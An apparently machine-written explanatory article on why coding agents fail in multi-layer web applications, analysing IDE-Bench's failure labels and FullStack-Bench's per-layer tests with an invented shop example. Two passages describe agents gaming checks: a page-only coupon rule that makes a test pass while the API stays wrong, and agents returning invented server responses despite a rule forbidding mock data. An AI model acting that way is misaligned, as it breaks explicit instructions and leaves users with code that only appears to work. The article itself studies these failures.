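# How LLM coding agents fail in multi-layer web applications: exploration loops, context loss and edits in the wrong place

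## How a coding agent works through a layered web application

A coding agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop to read, search, edit and run code until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit. Developers use coding agents to fix programs and add features. Many of these programs are web applications, which spread a single behaviour over several layers. Each layer has one role, such as displaying a page, receiving requests, applying business rules or storing data, and connects to the other layers through defined interfaces.

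Three of the many ways agents fail on layered web applications involve finding the right place to work and keeping track of it. In an exploration loop, the agent keeps reading and searching without making an edit. In context loss, it fails to use a requirement or finding that it had earlier in the same attempt. In a wrong modification point, it edits a file, function or layer where the change cannot produce the required behaviour.

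### One request, from the page to the database and back

One example is a small online shop whose pages are built with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. Its server uses Node.js, which runs JavaScript on the server, and Express, a framework that matches incoming web requests to functions. Its data are stored in MongoDB, a database of JSON-like documents (JSON is a text format of named fields). Together, these four tools are called the "MERN" stack.

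A customer opens the page for order 1042. Code in the page sends the request `GET /api/orders/1042`, and Express looks for a matching route. MDN's *Express Tutorial Part 4* defines a route as a combination of an HTTP verb such as GET or POST, a URL pattern and a function that handles matching requests. Before reaching that function, the request goes through middleware, functions that run in order and must each either answer the request or pass it on. One of them checks that the customer has logged in. The route function then takes the order number from the URL and calls a service function, which contains the business rules. (MDN's example application has no separate service layer; its controller functions access the data directly.) The service fetches the order through a model from Mongoose, a library that connects JavaScript code to MongoDB. According to Mongoose's *Schemas*, each schema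 corresponds to one MongoDB collection and defines the shape of its documents.

The data returns through the same layers in reverse order. The service selects the fields the page needs, the route function sends them as JSON with status code 200 (success), and the page computes and displays a total.

At every crossing between layers, the code on one side depends on details of the code on the other. Developers call these details a contract. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), a system for building complete web applications with agents, prescribes a plan format that lists the contract for each endpoint (an address on the server that accepts requests), including the path and method, the names and types of the request and response fields, and the status codes. Login state is also part of the contract. The shop's route function relies on the middleware to have identified the customer and attached that identity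 to the request under a name both sides use.

A single misnamed or missing field can break the contract between two programs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), language models build programs that the benchmark then calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one that required a field named `message`, but the benchmark sent `messages`, so the program returned status 400 and failed before the first test case. GPT-OSS-120B's program expected attachments with the fields `filename` and `content`, but the benchmark used `file_name` and `file_data`, which caused 30 failed executions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a compliance checker that returned its findings but left out a required true-or-false field, `compliant`, in all 50 cases of all three trials. That program did not crash, and only the benchmark's check of the response revealed the missing field.

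Some layers discard data without raising an error. In *Can Mongoose throw an error when data doesn't match schema?*, a question on MongoDB's forum, Sandra defined a schema with two fields, `type` and `productNo`, then saved a document that contained `type` and an extra field, `test`. Validation and the save both succeeded, but the stored document had no `test`.

Web applications in other languages have the same layers but use different components. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight unpublished repositories, one of which simulates a control centre for connected devices in Java. Handlers in the web framework Javalin receive the requests, services do the calculations, and the template engine Thymeleaf fills in HTML pages on the server. Unlike the shop, where Express sends JSON to the browser, this application passes named values from a handler to a template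 inside the same program, so there may be no separate API response to inspect. A service that omits a value causes the same failure in either design.

### The loop of search, read, edit and test

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and sets its limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it calls a tool, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the logged sequence of steps.

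Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model can change this order. In Codex, the loop ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool call, whether or not the tests pass.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, found a plain cycle of thought, tool call and observation in seven of them. In nine, the model selects the tools and steers the exploration. In a layered application, such an agent starts without a list of files to change, so it has to find the relevant files, functions and lines itself, a task called localization. Aider, an older tool, has the user choose the files.

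### Context window and cumulative tokens

Each tool call lengthens the history, which the harness sends to the model again at the next step. A longer history fills more of the context window and adds more to the run's cumulative tokens, two measures that people often confuse. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can handle in one step, including its output, as Bolin notes. Cumulative tokens are all the tokens processed over a run, so text sent ten times counts ten times.

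Suppose that a history grows by 5,000 tokens a step for 20 steps. The last prompt is 100,000 tokens long. But the model has processed 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and so on up to 100,000 at the twentieth. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the sum for *t* new tokens a step over *n* steps:

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,t = t\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The cumulative count here is 5,000 × 210, or 1,050,000 tokens, yet a model with a 200,000-token window would still have half of it free at the end of the run. If the run continued to 40 steps, the history would fill the window and the cumulative count would reach 4.1 million.

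Logs of real work show the same disproportion. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. When the history grew, it grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a step, so the 5,000 above is on the high side. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens the models processed, only 2.34 billion were counted as new at their step, and that figure includes old text that had dropped out of the providers' caches. A cache stores the results of earlier computation, which makes repeated text much cheaper but does not shorten the prompt.

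High token use may therefore be evidence that an agent was repeating its own steps, but it is poor evidence that the agent ran out of context. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 repair tasks from Python repositories. Among runs of the same task, agents that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, and accuracy stopped rising at intermediate token use.

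When a history gets too long, the harness can shorten it by summarising or deleting parts of it, which is called compaction. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares the common methods. Truncation deletes the oldest messages. Tool-result clearing keeps the record that the agent opened a file but replaces the contents with a placeholder. Summarisation has a model rewrite the history in fewer words, which can preserve an early finding or garble it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. However, Zhu and colleagues found compaction in only 9.7% of sessions, so a requirement lost in any other session usually needs a different explanation.

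### An order page without its discount

Order 1042 has a subtotal of 120 dollars and a coupon worth 20. The customer paid 100, but the order page shows 120. The fault is in the service:

```js
// server/services/orderService.js
async function getOrderSummary(number, userId) {
  const order = await Order.findOne({ number, user: userId });
  if (!order) return null;
  return {
    number: order.number,
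    items: order.items,
    couponCode: order.couponCode,
    subtotal: order.subtotal,
  };
}
```

The function builds a new object and copies four fields into it. The stored order has another field, `discount`, which the function does not copy. The route function passes the object on with status 200, and the page runs this line:

```js
const total = order.subtotal - (order.discount ?? 0);
```

The `??` operator substitutes a zero when the `discount` field is missing. This is sensible for orders without a coupon, but here the service omits a field it should return, and the zero hides the error by producing a plausible price. The reference patch, the known correct change to which an agent's edits are compared, adds one line to the service: `discount: order.discount`.

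An agent can find that line quickly by checking the data between the layers. A database query returns the order with `discount: 20`, so the checkout code stored it properly. A request to `/api/orders/1042` returns JSON without the field, so the fault must be in the route or the service, both short enough to read in full. The agent adds the line, repeats the request and checks the page. Mateega and colleagues supply tools for these checks in their MERN tasks: one sends API requests, one queries MongoDB and one operates the page in a browser.

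Text search is a worse way to start. A search for `discount` finds the page, the schema, the checkout code and the coupon settings, but it misses `orderService.js` because the bug is that this file never mentions `discount`.

**An exploration loop** could begin at this point. The agent opens the files that the search returned and finds nothing wrong with them. It searches for `total`, which returns `orderService.js` among dozens of other files. It may even open that file and move on, because every line in it is correct. It then reads the currency formatter, the formatter's tests and, for the third time, the order page. Mateega and colleagues describe agents "often circling the same areas without converging". A long search is not necessarily a loop, though. An agent that makes twelve reads, ruling out one layer after another, is diagnosing the problem well, but it is hard to tell from the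 outside whether a slow search will succeed.

**Context loss** takes more than one form. For example, the agent sees `discount: 20` in the database at step 3, but at step 25, after a long test log, it writes a script to add the "missing" discounts. In another case, it repairs the right function but names the new field `discountAmount`, although at step 2 it had read the page, which uses the name `discount`. The price stays at 120. Compaction may have deleted the earlier finding, or the finding may still be in the prompt but not affect what the model does. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, but they need different remedies. Rereading a file isn't necessarily a sign of context loss, since a careful agent also rereads a file after changing it.

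**A wrong modification point** can be an edit with no effect, such as a change to the currency formatter. A more troublesome version makes the symptom disappear. The response does contain the coupon code, so the agent could put this in the page and subtract the result:

```js
const discount = order.couponCode === "SAVE20" ? 20 : 0;
```

Order 1042 now shows 100. The API still omits the discount, so a mobile app or an invoice that uses the same endpoint is still wrong. The page will also be wrong again when a customer uses a coupon with a different code.

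| State of the code | Stored discount | Discount in the API response | Page shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 20 | missing | 120 |
| Service returns `discount` | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Service returns `discountAmount` | 20 | 20, under a name the page does not use | 120 |
| Coupon rule in the page | 20 | missing | 100 |

Whether the coupon rule is in the wrong place depends on the required behaviour. If the only requirement is that this page show 100 for this order, the edit succeeds. If the API has to return the discount, no edit to the page can achieve it. Mateega and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which an agent edits a helper or interface file while the bug is in a backend service, so the change cannot affect the failing tests. The coupon rule, by contrast, does affect a test that checks only the page.

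Code can also work but be in a place that the project's rules forbid. *ContextCov* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from the editor VS Code, in which an agent puts a utility for file paths next to the code that calls it, although the architecture reserves a lower layer for such utilities. This placement breaches the architecture, but it is not a wrong modification point in the sense used here, because the utility would still work.

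### Why layers might make these failures more likely

The discount example is invented, and an agent could also overlook an omitted field in a single-file program. But layered code has properties that could plausibly make all three failures more common. Each of these effects is a hypothesis that the evidence may contradict.

Indirection makes it hard to trace code across layers. The React page sends a string over HTTP instead of calling the service by name, and Express connects that string to a function, so a map of which file imports which shows no link between the page and the service. Imports inside the server can also be hard to follow. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) tested Claude Code on 30 tasks in a blogging backend of about 3,500 lines, written in the Python framework FastAPI. Without extra help, Claude Code opened or edited 90.0% of the required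 files on tasks whose keywords led to all of them, and 76.2% on tasks where Paipuru judged that keywords would not lead to some of the files.

That gap is only suggestive. Results varied by more than 20 percentage points around both averages, and an agent gets credit for opening a file regardless of what it then does there. The category is also a little doubtful. In one task the agent must add a parameter to the class `BaseRepository`, and the "hidden" file is `database.py`, which creates the repositories. But in Paipuru's own dependency graph, `database.py` imports the file that defines the class, so searching for the class name might well turn up `database.py`. A proper test would keep the task the same and vary only the indirection.

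Conventions are another possible cause. In an example from MDN, the file `wiki.js` defines a route `/about`, and the main application file attaches that module under `/wiki`. The browser requests `/wiki/about`, but an agent that searches the server code for that string finds nothing. The order of routes also matters. If `/book/:bookId` comes before `/book/create`, it captures requests for both, because the placeholder `:bookId` matches any text. The function that handles `/book/create` then never runs, even if its code is correct, and an agent can't discover this by reading that function alone.

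Names repeat from layer to layer. The backend in Paipuru's study has an `articles.py` among its domain models, another among its schemas and a third among its database repositories. A search for "articles" finds all of them, and an edit to the wrong one can look reasonable in review.

Tests that cover only one layer can also miss a fault. A test of the order page often supplies a made-up response instead of calling the server. If that response includes `discount: 20`, the test passes even though the real API omits the field. A test of the service that checks only the subtotal passes as well. AI Weekender's *How Coding Agents Actually Work Under the Hood* gives a similar anecdote from a developer. After a small change to the interface, all tests passed, but something else in the web application had broken, and it stayed broken through several rounds of reported fixes. The post does not identify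 the cause.

Layers may also help an agent. A model that has seen thousands of Express projects can guess what a directory named `services` contains, and in the discount example the agent could inspect the data at the boundary between page and server and rule out half of the application. Web tasks also differ from the Python library tasks in most benchmarks in language, framework and test quality. So a low success rate on a web application, like the one Mateega and colleagues report for their Java repository, does not by itself show that the layers caused the failures.

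## Automatic failure labels on a benchmark with full-stack tasks

The Java repository with the low success rate belongs to IDE-Bench, a benchmark that Mateega and colleagues released in January 2026. It gives agents tools similar to those in an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with built-in tools for searching, running and testing programs. The tasks include full web applications, and the benchmark's makers reported counts for all three failures. However, they counted them by applying fixed thresholds to logs, and the thresholds often measure something other than what the labels suggest.

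### Eighty tasks and 6,000 runs

IDE-Bench has eight repositories with ten tasks each. Two of the repositories are web applications with pages, server code and stored data. SmartHub Operations Center, described earlier, is a Java control centre for connected devices. Its tasks include fixing calculations in services, writing route handlers and correcting the flow of data from services to pages. Cross-Lingual Document Translator is a MERN application in which users log in, translate documents and look up past translations. Agents have to add features such as favourites, split the translation history into pages, or change how login works.

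A third repository, Event Callback System, is a web service written in TypeScript (JavaScript with type declarations) that notifies other programs of events. The other five contain C, C++ and Python programs, including a game engine and a tool for analysing network logs. No model could have memorised the solutions, because the repositories were unpublished at the time. The game engine has since been published as a sample.

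Each run starts in a fresh container with a description of the task. The harness defines 17 tools, including the API, database and browser tools for MERN tasks, and blocks access to the test files. The run ends when the agent finishes or after 100 iterations, each consisting of one model turn and its tool calls. The harness then runs the tests, and the run succeeds only if all of them pass. Each of the 15 models attempts every task five times, for a total of 6,000 runs.

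The best models solved most tasks at the first attempt, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.5%, GPT-5.2 at 85% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 83.75%. Given five attempts, GPT-5.2 solved 95% at least once. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, solved 2.5% at the first attempt and 8.75% within five. Stronger agents have since replaced all 15 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, and the results page that Mateega and colleagues maintain lists no newer ones.

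The leading models did worse on the web repositories:

| Repositories | Best model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python network analyser | Opus 4.5, 100% | GPT-5.2, 98% | Sonnet 4.5, 98% |
| Four C and C++ repositories (one also has Python) | Sonnet 4.5, 90.5% | Opus 4.5, 89.5% | GPT-5.2, 88.5% |
| TypeScript service and MERN application | GPT-5.2, 79% | Opus 4.5, 77% | Sonnet 4.5, 76% |
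| Java web application | GPT-5.2, 64% | Gemini 3 Pro, 58% | Sonnet 4.5, 54% |

The paper calls these figures "mean pass@5", the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts. That label can't be right for the Java application, because with ten tasks the share must be a multiple of 10%. The figures are probably the share of all 50 attempts that succeeded.

Two tasks account for much of the Java gap. No model solved tasks 9 and 10 of SmartHub, the Java application, or task 10 of the TypeScript service. Without those three tasks, GPT-5.2's rates would be nearly the same, at 80% on the Java application and 83% on the TypeScript and MERN pair. Sonnet 4.5's would still differ, at 68% and 80%. All three tasks are solvable, since the reference patches pass every test, but with only ten tasks, two hard ones can make a whole stack look difficult.

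A run can also be labelled a failure when it is nearly correct. On one task in the TypeScript service, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of the 12 tests in all five attempts, which counted as 15 failures. Opus 4.5 also passed 92.3% of the tests on a translator task that it never solved. Mateega and colleagues think the failed tests mostly concern output formats and edge cases. An agent can fail this way even if it found the right layer and remembered everything it read there.

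### What the three rules count

To explain the failures, Mateega and colleagues defined 12 labels, each with a rule that a program can check against the logs. A failed run can get several labels. They also wrote a plain-language description of each label, as a developer might see the problem. For the three labels closest to the failures examined here, the rules and the descriptions differ considerably.

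| Label | Rule | Plain-language description |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite Exploration | More than 15 consecutive iterations without an edit attempt | The agent keeps opening and reading files but never commits to a fix |
| Context Loss | The agent re-reads the same file more than five times | The agent loses track of requirements or earlier discoveries |
| Wrong File Targeting | More than 50% of edits fail, and the agent explored less than 30% of the available files | The agent edits the wrong layer or module, so the change cannot affect the failing tests |

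The rule for Infinite Exploration comes closest to matching its description. An agent stuck in an exploration loop will usually go more than 15 iterations without an edit, but so will an agent that builds the application, starts the server, sends requests, queries the database and works through the test results. The rule applies whatever the agent does in those iterations, even after a correct edit, when the agent is checking its work.

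The harness may have prolonged some searches. Its `codebase_search` tool finds exact text, but the instructions to the models describe it as "semantic search", or search by meaning. A model relying on that description could enter "where order totals are calculated", find nothing and try another phrase. Agents followed one `codebase_search` call with another 81.5% of the time. Mateega and colleagues interpret this repetition as refinement, and some of it surely was, but a misdescribed tool would produce the same pattern.

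**Re-reading and context loss.** The rule for Context Loss has a more serious problem, which is that the harness gives agents a good reason to re-read files. Its main editing tool, `edit_file`, requires the numbers of the lines to change. Once an agent inserts or deletes a line, the numbers below it shift, so a careful agent reads the file again before its next edit. Agents went straight from editing to reading 55.9% of the time, and from editing to running a command only 8.0% of the time. Several edits to one file could therefore be enough to trigger the label in an agent that has forgotten nothing. (The harness also offers a search-and-replace tool that needs no line numbers.)

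The overlap between labels fits this explanation. Another label, Thrashing/Backtracking, applies when an agent edits one file more than four times. It occurred together with Context Loss in 599 failed runs (68% of all Context Loss cases), compared with about 250 expected if the two labels were unrelated. Mateega and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that agents lose track of requirements and then enter unstable cycles of edits. That may be true of some runs, but the overlap is weak evidence of forgetting, because frequent edits to a file lead to frequent reads of it even when the agent has forgotten nothing.

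The rule also misses context loss when the agent doesn't re-read files. For example, the agent that called the shop's new field `discountAmount` may have opened each file only once.

**Failed edits and wrong layers.** Wrong File Targeting is the least useful of the three labels, because its rule does not check which file or layer the agent edited. In these logs, an edit "fails" when the tool does not apply it successfully, for example because of a syntax error. An edit to the wrong layer normally succeeds, so an agent that puts the coupon rule in the shop's page with a single edit does not get the label, while one that keeps sending invalid edits to the right file can. The rule's second condition adds little, since in a large repository a good agent may need to read far fewer than 30% of the files.

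Failed edits also can't be compared across languages. The harness checks the syntax and reports errors after an edit to a Python file, but the paper describes no such check for Java or JavaScript. This probably helps explain why two repositories with Python code account for 82% of the cases labeled Syntax Error Loop. Mateega and colleagues attribute this to the demands of Python's syntax. On their results page, Wrong File Targeting makes up 3.4% of all labels, or roughly 200 runs. The true number of edits in the wrong layer could be much higher or lower.

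Every task came with a reference patch, which would have allowed a better check. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in large software systems, uses such patches for its labels. If an agent neither reads nor edits a file that the reference solution changes, that is evidence that it missed the location. If it reads the file but doesn't edit it, it probably overlooked a necessary change. LoLBench sensibly treats these matches as suspicions that need further analysis, since a different fix in a different file may also be correct. The same check would have flagged the coupon rule in the shop, because that agent never edits `orderService.js`.

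An agent can find the right file and still make its change in the wrong place. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 agents on 500 repair tasks from Python repositories. Twelve tasks needed only a small change to one file, yet no agent solved them. The best agent on each task found the correct file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10. The paper attributes 10 of the 12 failures to poor architectural judgment, such as fixing a symptom in the calling code when the cause was in the function it called. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent changed four files that deal with displays, while the reference patch changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. These are libraries, not web applications, but the mistake resembles the one with the coupon rule, and neither a count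 of failed edits nor a list of edited files would reliably reveal it.

A language model can also label failures by reading the log. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of larger repairs and features, GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one category. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was stuck in a loop in 101 of 533 failed runs, but Claude Opus 4.1 in only 6 of 689, so the frequency of loops can differ greatly between models on the same benchmark. It attributed 5 of the Sonnet 4 failures and 25 of the Opus 4.1 failures to edits in an incorrect file. A language model can also distinguish a test from an aimless search, which the IDE-Bench rules cannot do. But a model that reads only the last 20 turns will often miss something the agent found early in a long run and later ignored.

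### Which repositories had the most cases

Mateega and colleagues report 73 cases of Infinite Exploration in the Java application, 31.5% of all cases with that label in the benchmark. If the cases were spread evenly over the eight repositories, each would have 12.5%, so the Java application had two and a half times its even share. The MERN application had 200 cases of Context Loss, 22.9% of the total for that label and nearly twice an even share.

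Each repository had about 750 runs (ten tasks, five attempts, 15 models), enough to estimate failure rates. Infinite Exploration occurred in about 9.7% of runs on the Java application and 3.0% of runs elsewhere. Context Loss occurred in about 26.7% of runs on the MERN application and 12.9% elsewhere.

But these rates exaggerate the difference. Only failed runs were labeled, so a repository where agents fail more often will have more cases of almost every type of failure, and the paper describes both web applications as unusually hard. A fairer comparison would divide the cases by the number of failed runs in each repository. The paper's text does not give that number, but the other figures limit what it could be.

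About 3,170 runs failed across the benchmark. The MERN application would account for about 396 of them if it had failed at the average rate. It was harder than average, so 396 is a reasonable minimum. The maximum assumes that every run failed except those known to have succeeded. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had 50 attempts each and succeeded in at least 74%, 76% and 68% of them, a total of 109 runs, which leaves at most 641 failures. The share of failed runs with Context Loss is therefore between about 31% (200/641) and 51% (200/396). The same reasoning gives a maximum of 662 failures for the Java application.

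| | Infinite Exploration in the Java application | Context Loss in the MERN application |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 73 | 200 |
| Share of all cases with this label | 31.5% | 22.9% |
| Share of this repository's runs | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| Share of runs in the other seven | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| Share of this repository's failed runs | 11–18% | 31–51% |
| Share of failed runs in the other seven | about 6% | 24–27% |

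After this adjustment, Infinite Exploration is still more common among failed runs in the Java application than elsewhere, nearly twice as common even at the low end. The evidence for an excess of Context Loss in the MERN application is weaker. The difference could be large or as small as 31% against 27%, in which case most of the 200 cases would reflect the difficulty of the repository.

Neither result shows that layers were the cause. The benchmark has only one Java web application and one MERN application, so the results cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of file length, documentation or the particular ten tasks. Runs on the same task are also not independent. Each task had 75 attempts, so a single badly described Java task could in principle have produced all 73 cases of Infinite Exploration.

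Trouble with tools is another possible cause. The Java application also had 142 runs with five or more failed tool calls, 26.2% of all such runs. An agent struggling with a build command is not editing, so those iterations count toward the limit of 15. Mateega and colleagues attribute the long exploration to the Java application's many modules, framework conventions and layers, which make the right places to edit hard to find. This is plausible and matches the difficulties with routes and templates described earlier, but to confirm it they would need to show what the agents were doing in those iterations.

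### Did the layers fill the context window?

For the MERN application, Mateega and colleagues suggest that multi-layer architectures "overwhelm agent context windows", so agents may lose track of which layer they are modifying. Their token figures offer little support for this.

Each model's average run used between 105,000 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 1.4 million (Opus 4.5) cumulative tokens. Dividing each model's average by its average number of iterations gives only 7,000 to 25,000 tokens per iteration. If the history grew steadily from a small start, the last prompt in an average run would be about twice that size, or at most 50,000 tokens.

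Grok 4.1 Fast's results show most clearly that a full context window doesn't explain every failure labeled Context Loss. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025) gives the model's context window as 2 million tokens. Its average run on IDE-Bench used 209,000 tokens in total, and three quarters of its runs used no more than 265,000. Yet 152 of its 400 runs failed with the Context Loss label. At most 100 runs can have used more than 265,000 tokens, so in at least 52 of the 152 failures, Grok re-read files even though all the prompts added together would have filled at most about 13% of the window.

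Once a history exceeds 25 messages, the harness cuts it to about 80% of the model's context window. It always keeps the system message, the first user message and the most recent turns. An agent could lose a finding from the middle of a long run and reasonably re-read the file to recover it. But if the first user message contains the task description, as one would expect, this truncation can't remove the original requirements.

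Mateega and colleagues break down tokens by model and not by repository, so the averages could hide some very long runs on the MERN application. The running times do not suggest this. Its runs took 8.4 minutes on average, the fourth longest of the eight repositories, while the Java runs took 12.4 minutes. (Time is only a rough guide to length, since it includes slow commands and delays at the model's provider.)

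Agents do run out of context in other settings. *TeleSWEBench* (2026) tests them on srsRAN, a very large codebase for 5G mobile networks. Exploring files for the medium and difficult tasks often exceeded the context window, and runs aborted before the agent had found where to edit. These aborted runs are much more direct evidence of a full window than an agent re-reading a file for the sixth time. A model may also overlook a finding in a prompt that is far from full, but testing this requires varying the context length while keeping the task the same.

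### Long exploration in successful runs

Mateega and colleagues report the labels only for failed runs. We cannot tell whether a pattern is a sign of failure without knowing how often it also occurs in successful runs. If successful agents re-read a file six times just as often, the label does not help explain why the others failed.

99.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's iterations are classified in the logs as exploration, the highest share of any model, yet it solved 83.75% of the tasks at the first attempt. Its runs averaged 65.5 iterations, and only 0.9% of those iterations, or about 0.6 per run, contained a successful edit. That is too few to account for the solved tasks, each of which needs at least one code change, so the edit log must have missed some changes. Perhaps Opus often wrote files with shell commands. The grader would still detect those changes because it uses Git to compare the code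 before and after.

At least half of Opus's runs reached 100 iterations, and the paper also gives 100 as the median for its successful runs. A run of that length needs at least six iterations with edit attempts, spread fairly evenly, to avoid going 16 iterations in a row without one. Opus averaged fewer than one such iteration per run in the logs, so most of its long runs must have met the rule for Infinite Exploration. Many of these runs solved the task and were therefore left out of the failure counts.

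Opus is an extreme case, but differences in working style are common. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzed 143,209 runs and found that agents with nearly equal success rates can have consistently different workflows. A threshold of 15 iterations or five re-readings will therefore flag some models far more often than others, even when they solve the same number of tasks.

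Task difficulty creates a similar problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful ones, and the failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often. The IDE-Bench rules that count repeated actions are more likely to apply in longer runs, so they will partly measure task difficulty.

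Comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task would remove much of this problem, and IDE-Bench has the data to do this, with five attempts per task. Finding out why an agent kept reading would still require examining the runs closely, as in *Failure as a Process* (2026), which links how failures occur to their causes.

### Editing too early

The most common failure label on IDE-Bench is Premature Editing, which applies when an agent reads fewer than three different files before its first edit. Mateega and colleagues found it in 1,998 failed runs (63.0%), compared with about 230 for the opposite problem, Infinite Exploration.

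The figure depends heavily on the weakest models. Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok Code Fast 1 and DeepSeek R1 each had roughly 300 cases or more, and together they made up over three fifths of the total. They solved between 2.5% and 20% of the tasks at the first attempt, so they also accounted for a large part of the failed runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and the three Claude models had only 8 to 30 cases each. Sonnet 4.5's failures were usually labelled Context Loss (74.6%, or about 50 runs). Most failures of strong agents therefore probably don't begin with a hasty edit.

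Like the other rules, this one can penalise good work. An agent that checks the shop's data between the layers needs to read only two files, the route and the service, before it adds the missing line. That edit would count as premature if the run then failed for any reason, such as a formatting error in another part of the task.

Still, early edits are strongly associated with failure. Models that averaged at least eight tool calls before their first edit succeeded in 60.2% of runs, while those that averaged fewer than four succeeded in 6.9%. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found a correlation of 0.68 between the time of the first edit and the success rate among their 19 agents. Mateega and colleagues conclude that prompts should require agents to search and read before they change anything.

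These comparisons can't show whether that advice is good, because they compare different models, and a stronger model may both read more and write better code. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the size of the required change barely affected when agents began editing. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on every task, while an agent with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. The timing of the first edit may therefore mostly reflect which model the agent uses. Testing whether reading first helps would require making the same model wait on some runs and not on others.

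Early editing and long exploration can also occur in the same run. In 435 failed runs across the benchmark, the agent edited after reading fewer than three files and re-read some file more than five times. Some of these agents may have made a hasty first edit, seen it fail and only then begun to search the code. Grok Code Fast 1 had one of the highest rates of Premature Editing, but also the highest ratio of reading to editing of the 15 models (5.29 to 1). It succeeded in only 9% of its runs.

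## Test results from building, extending and repairing whole web applications

Unlike counts of failed edits and repeated reads, tests of the finished application can show which layer is broken if they check the page, the server and the database separately.

### Checking each layer of a new application

*FullStack-Agent*, the source of the endpoint plan described earlier, also includes a benchmark called FullStack-Bench. Agents build 101 web applications from scratch, each from a written request, and language models judge the results. In 647 page tests, a model operates the site in a browser. In 604 server tests, a model looks up the endpoints, sends requests and reads the responses. In 389 database tests, a model reads the column names and first five rows of every table and decides whether the required data is there. Four volunteers with computing degrees checked 200 verdicts of each kind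 and agreed with 90.5% of the page verdicts, 94.0% of the server verdicts and 97.5% of the database verdicts.

The benchmark also tests the connections between layers. It collects the database's log while a page or server test runs, and the main score counts a pass only if the log contains the reads or writes that the action required. A server that returns an invented list of orders can pass the page or server test but fails the log check.

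The table gives the scores with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model from 2025. FullStack-Dev is the paper's own system, OpenHands and Qwen-Code are general coding agents, and the other three specialise in websites.

| System | Page tests | Page tests with log check | Server tests | Server tests with log check | Database tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8% | 64.7% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
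| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% | 56.0% | 67.2% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% | 40.4% | 64.9% | 35.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9% | 36.2% | 59.3% | 25.8% | 68.4% |
| TDDev | 23.3% | 21.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% | 20.3% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% |

All six systems did better on the server tests than on the page tests without the log check, but five did worse on the server tests with it. OpenHands lost 45% of its server passes to the check, even though its applications passed 72.5% of the database tests. OpenHands seems to have often built suitable tables and a server that returned suitable responses, without connecting the two.

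The prompt for the five rival systems had forbidden this by requiring every data operation to use the database and ruling out mock data. The test results don't show whether an agent that produced such a server had lost track of the rule during a long run (context loss) or taken a shortcut to get past an error.

FullStack-Dev lost only 7% of its server passes. Part of the reason may be a tool that starts the server, sends one request and returns the response along with the server's console output. Without this tool, its score on server tests with the log check fell from 77.8% to 57.9%, and the agent that writes the server needed 115.5 iterations on average instead of 74.9. The page score fell by less than three points. (Removing the browser tool as well brought the server score back up to 61.9%, so differences of a few points may be noise.)

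### Which errors lie between layers

The paper also sorts a sample of errors into categories. It describes the sample as 300 errors, 50 from each system, but there were probably 300 per layer, because each layer's percentages add up to about 100 and all correspond to whole numbers out of 300. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the paper's categories describe symptoms.

| Test | Error | Share | Likely place of the fault |
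|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Function not implemented | 29.7% | Any layer |
| Page | Component does not respond | 23.7% | Page, or between page and server |
| Page | Site does not start | 14.3% | Unclear |
| Page | Page fails to fetch data from the server | 9.7% | Between page and server |
| Page | Error when submitting a form | 9.7% | Often between page and server |
| Page | Missing file or module, syntax error, wrong colours | 13.0% | Page |
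| Server | Invented response, no use of the database | 34.3% | Between server and database |
| Server | Endpoint not implemented | 33.3% | Server |
| Server | Server cannot connect properly to the database | 19.7% | Between server and database |
| Server | Server does not start | 12.7% | Server |
| Database | Database empty | 46.7% | Database, or between server and database |
| Database | Some fields missing | 26.0% | Database |
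| Database | Tables missing | 19.7% | Database |
| Database | Existing data not quite sufficient | 7.7% | Database |

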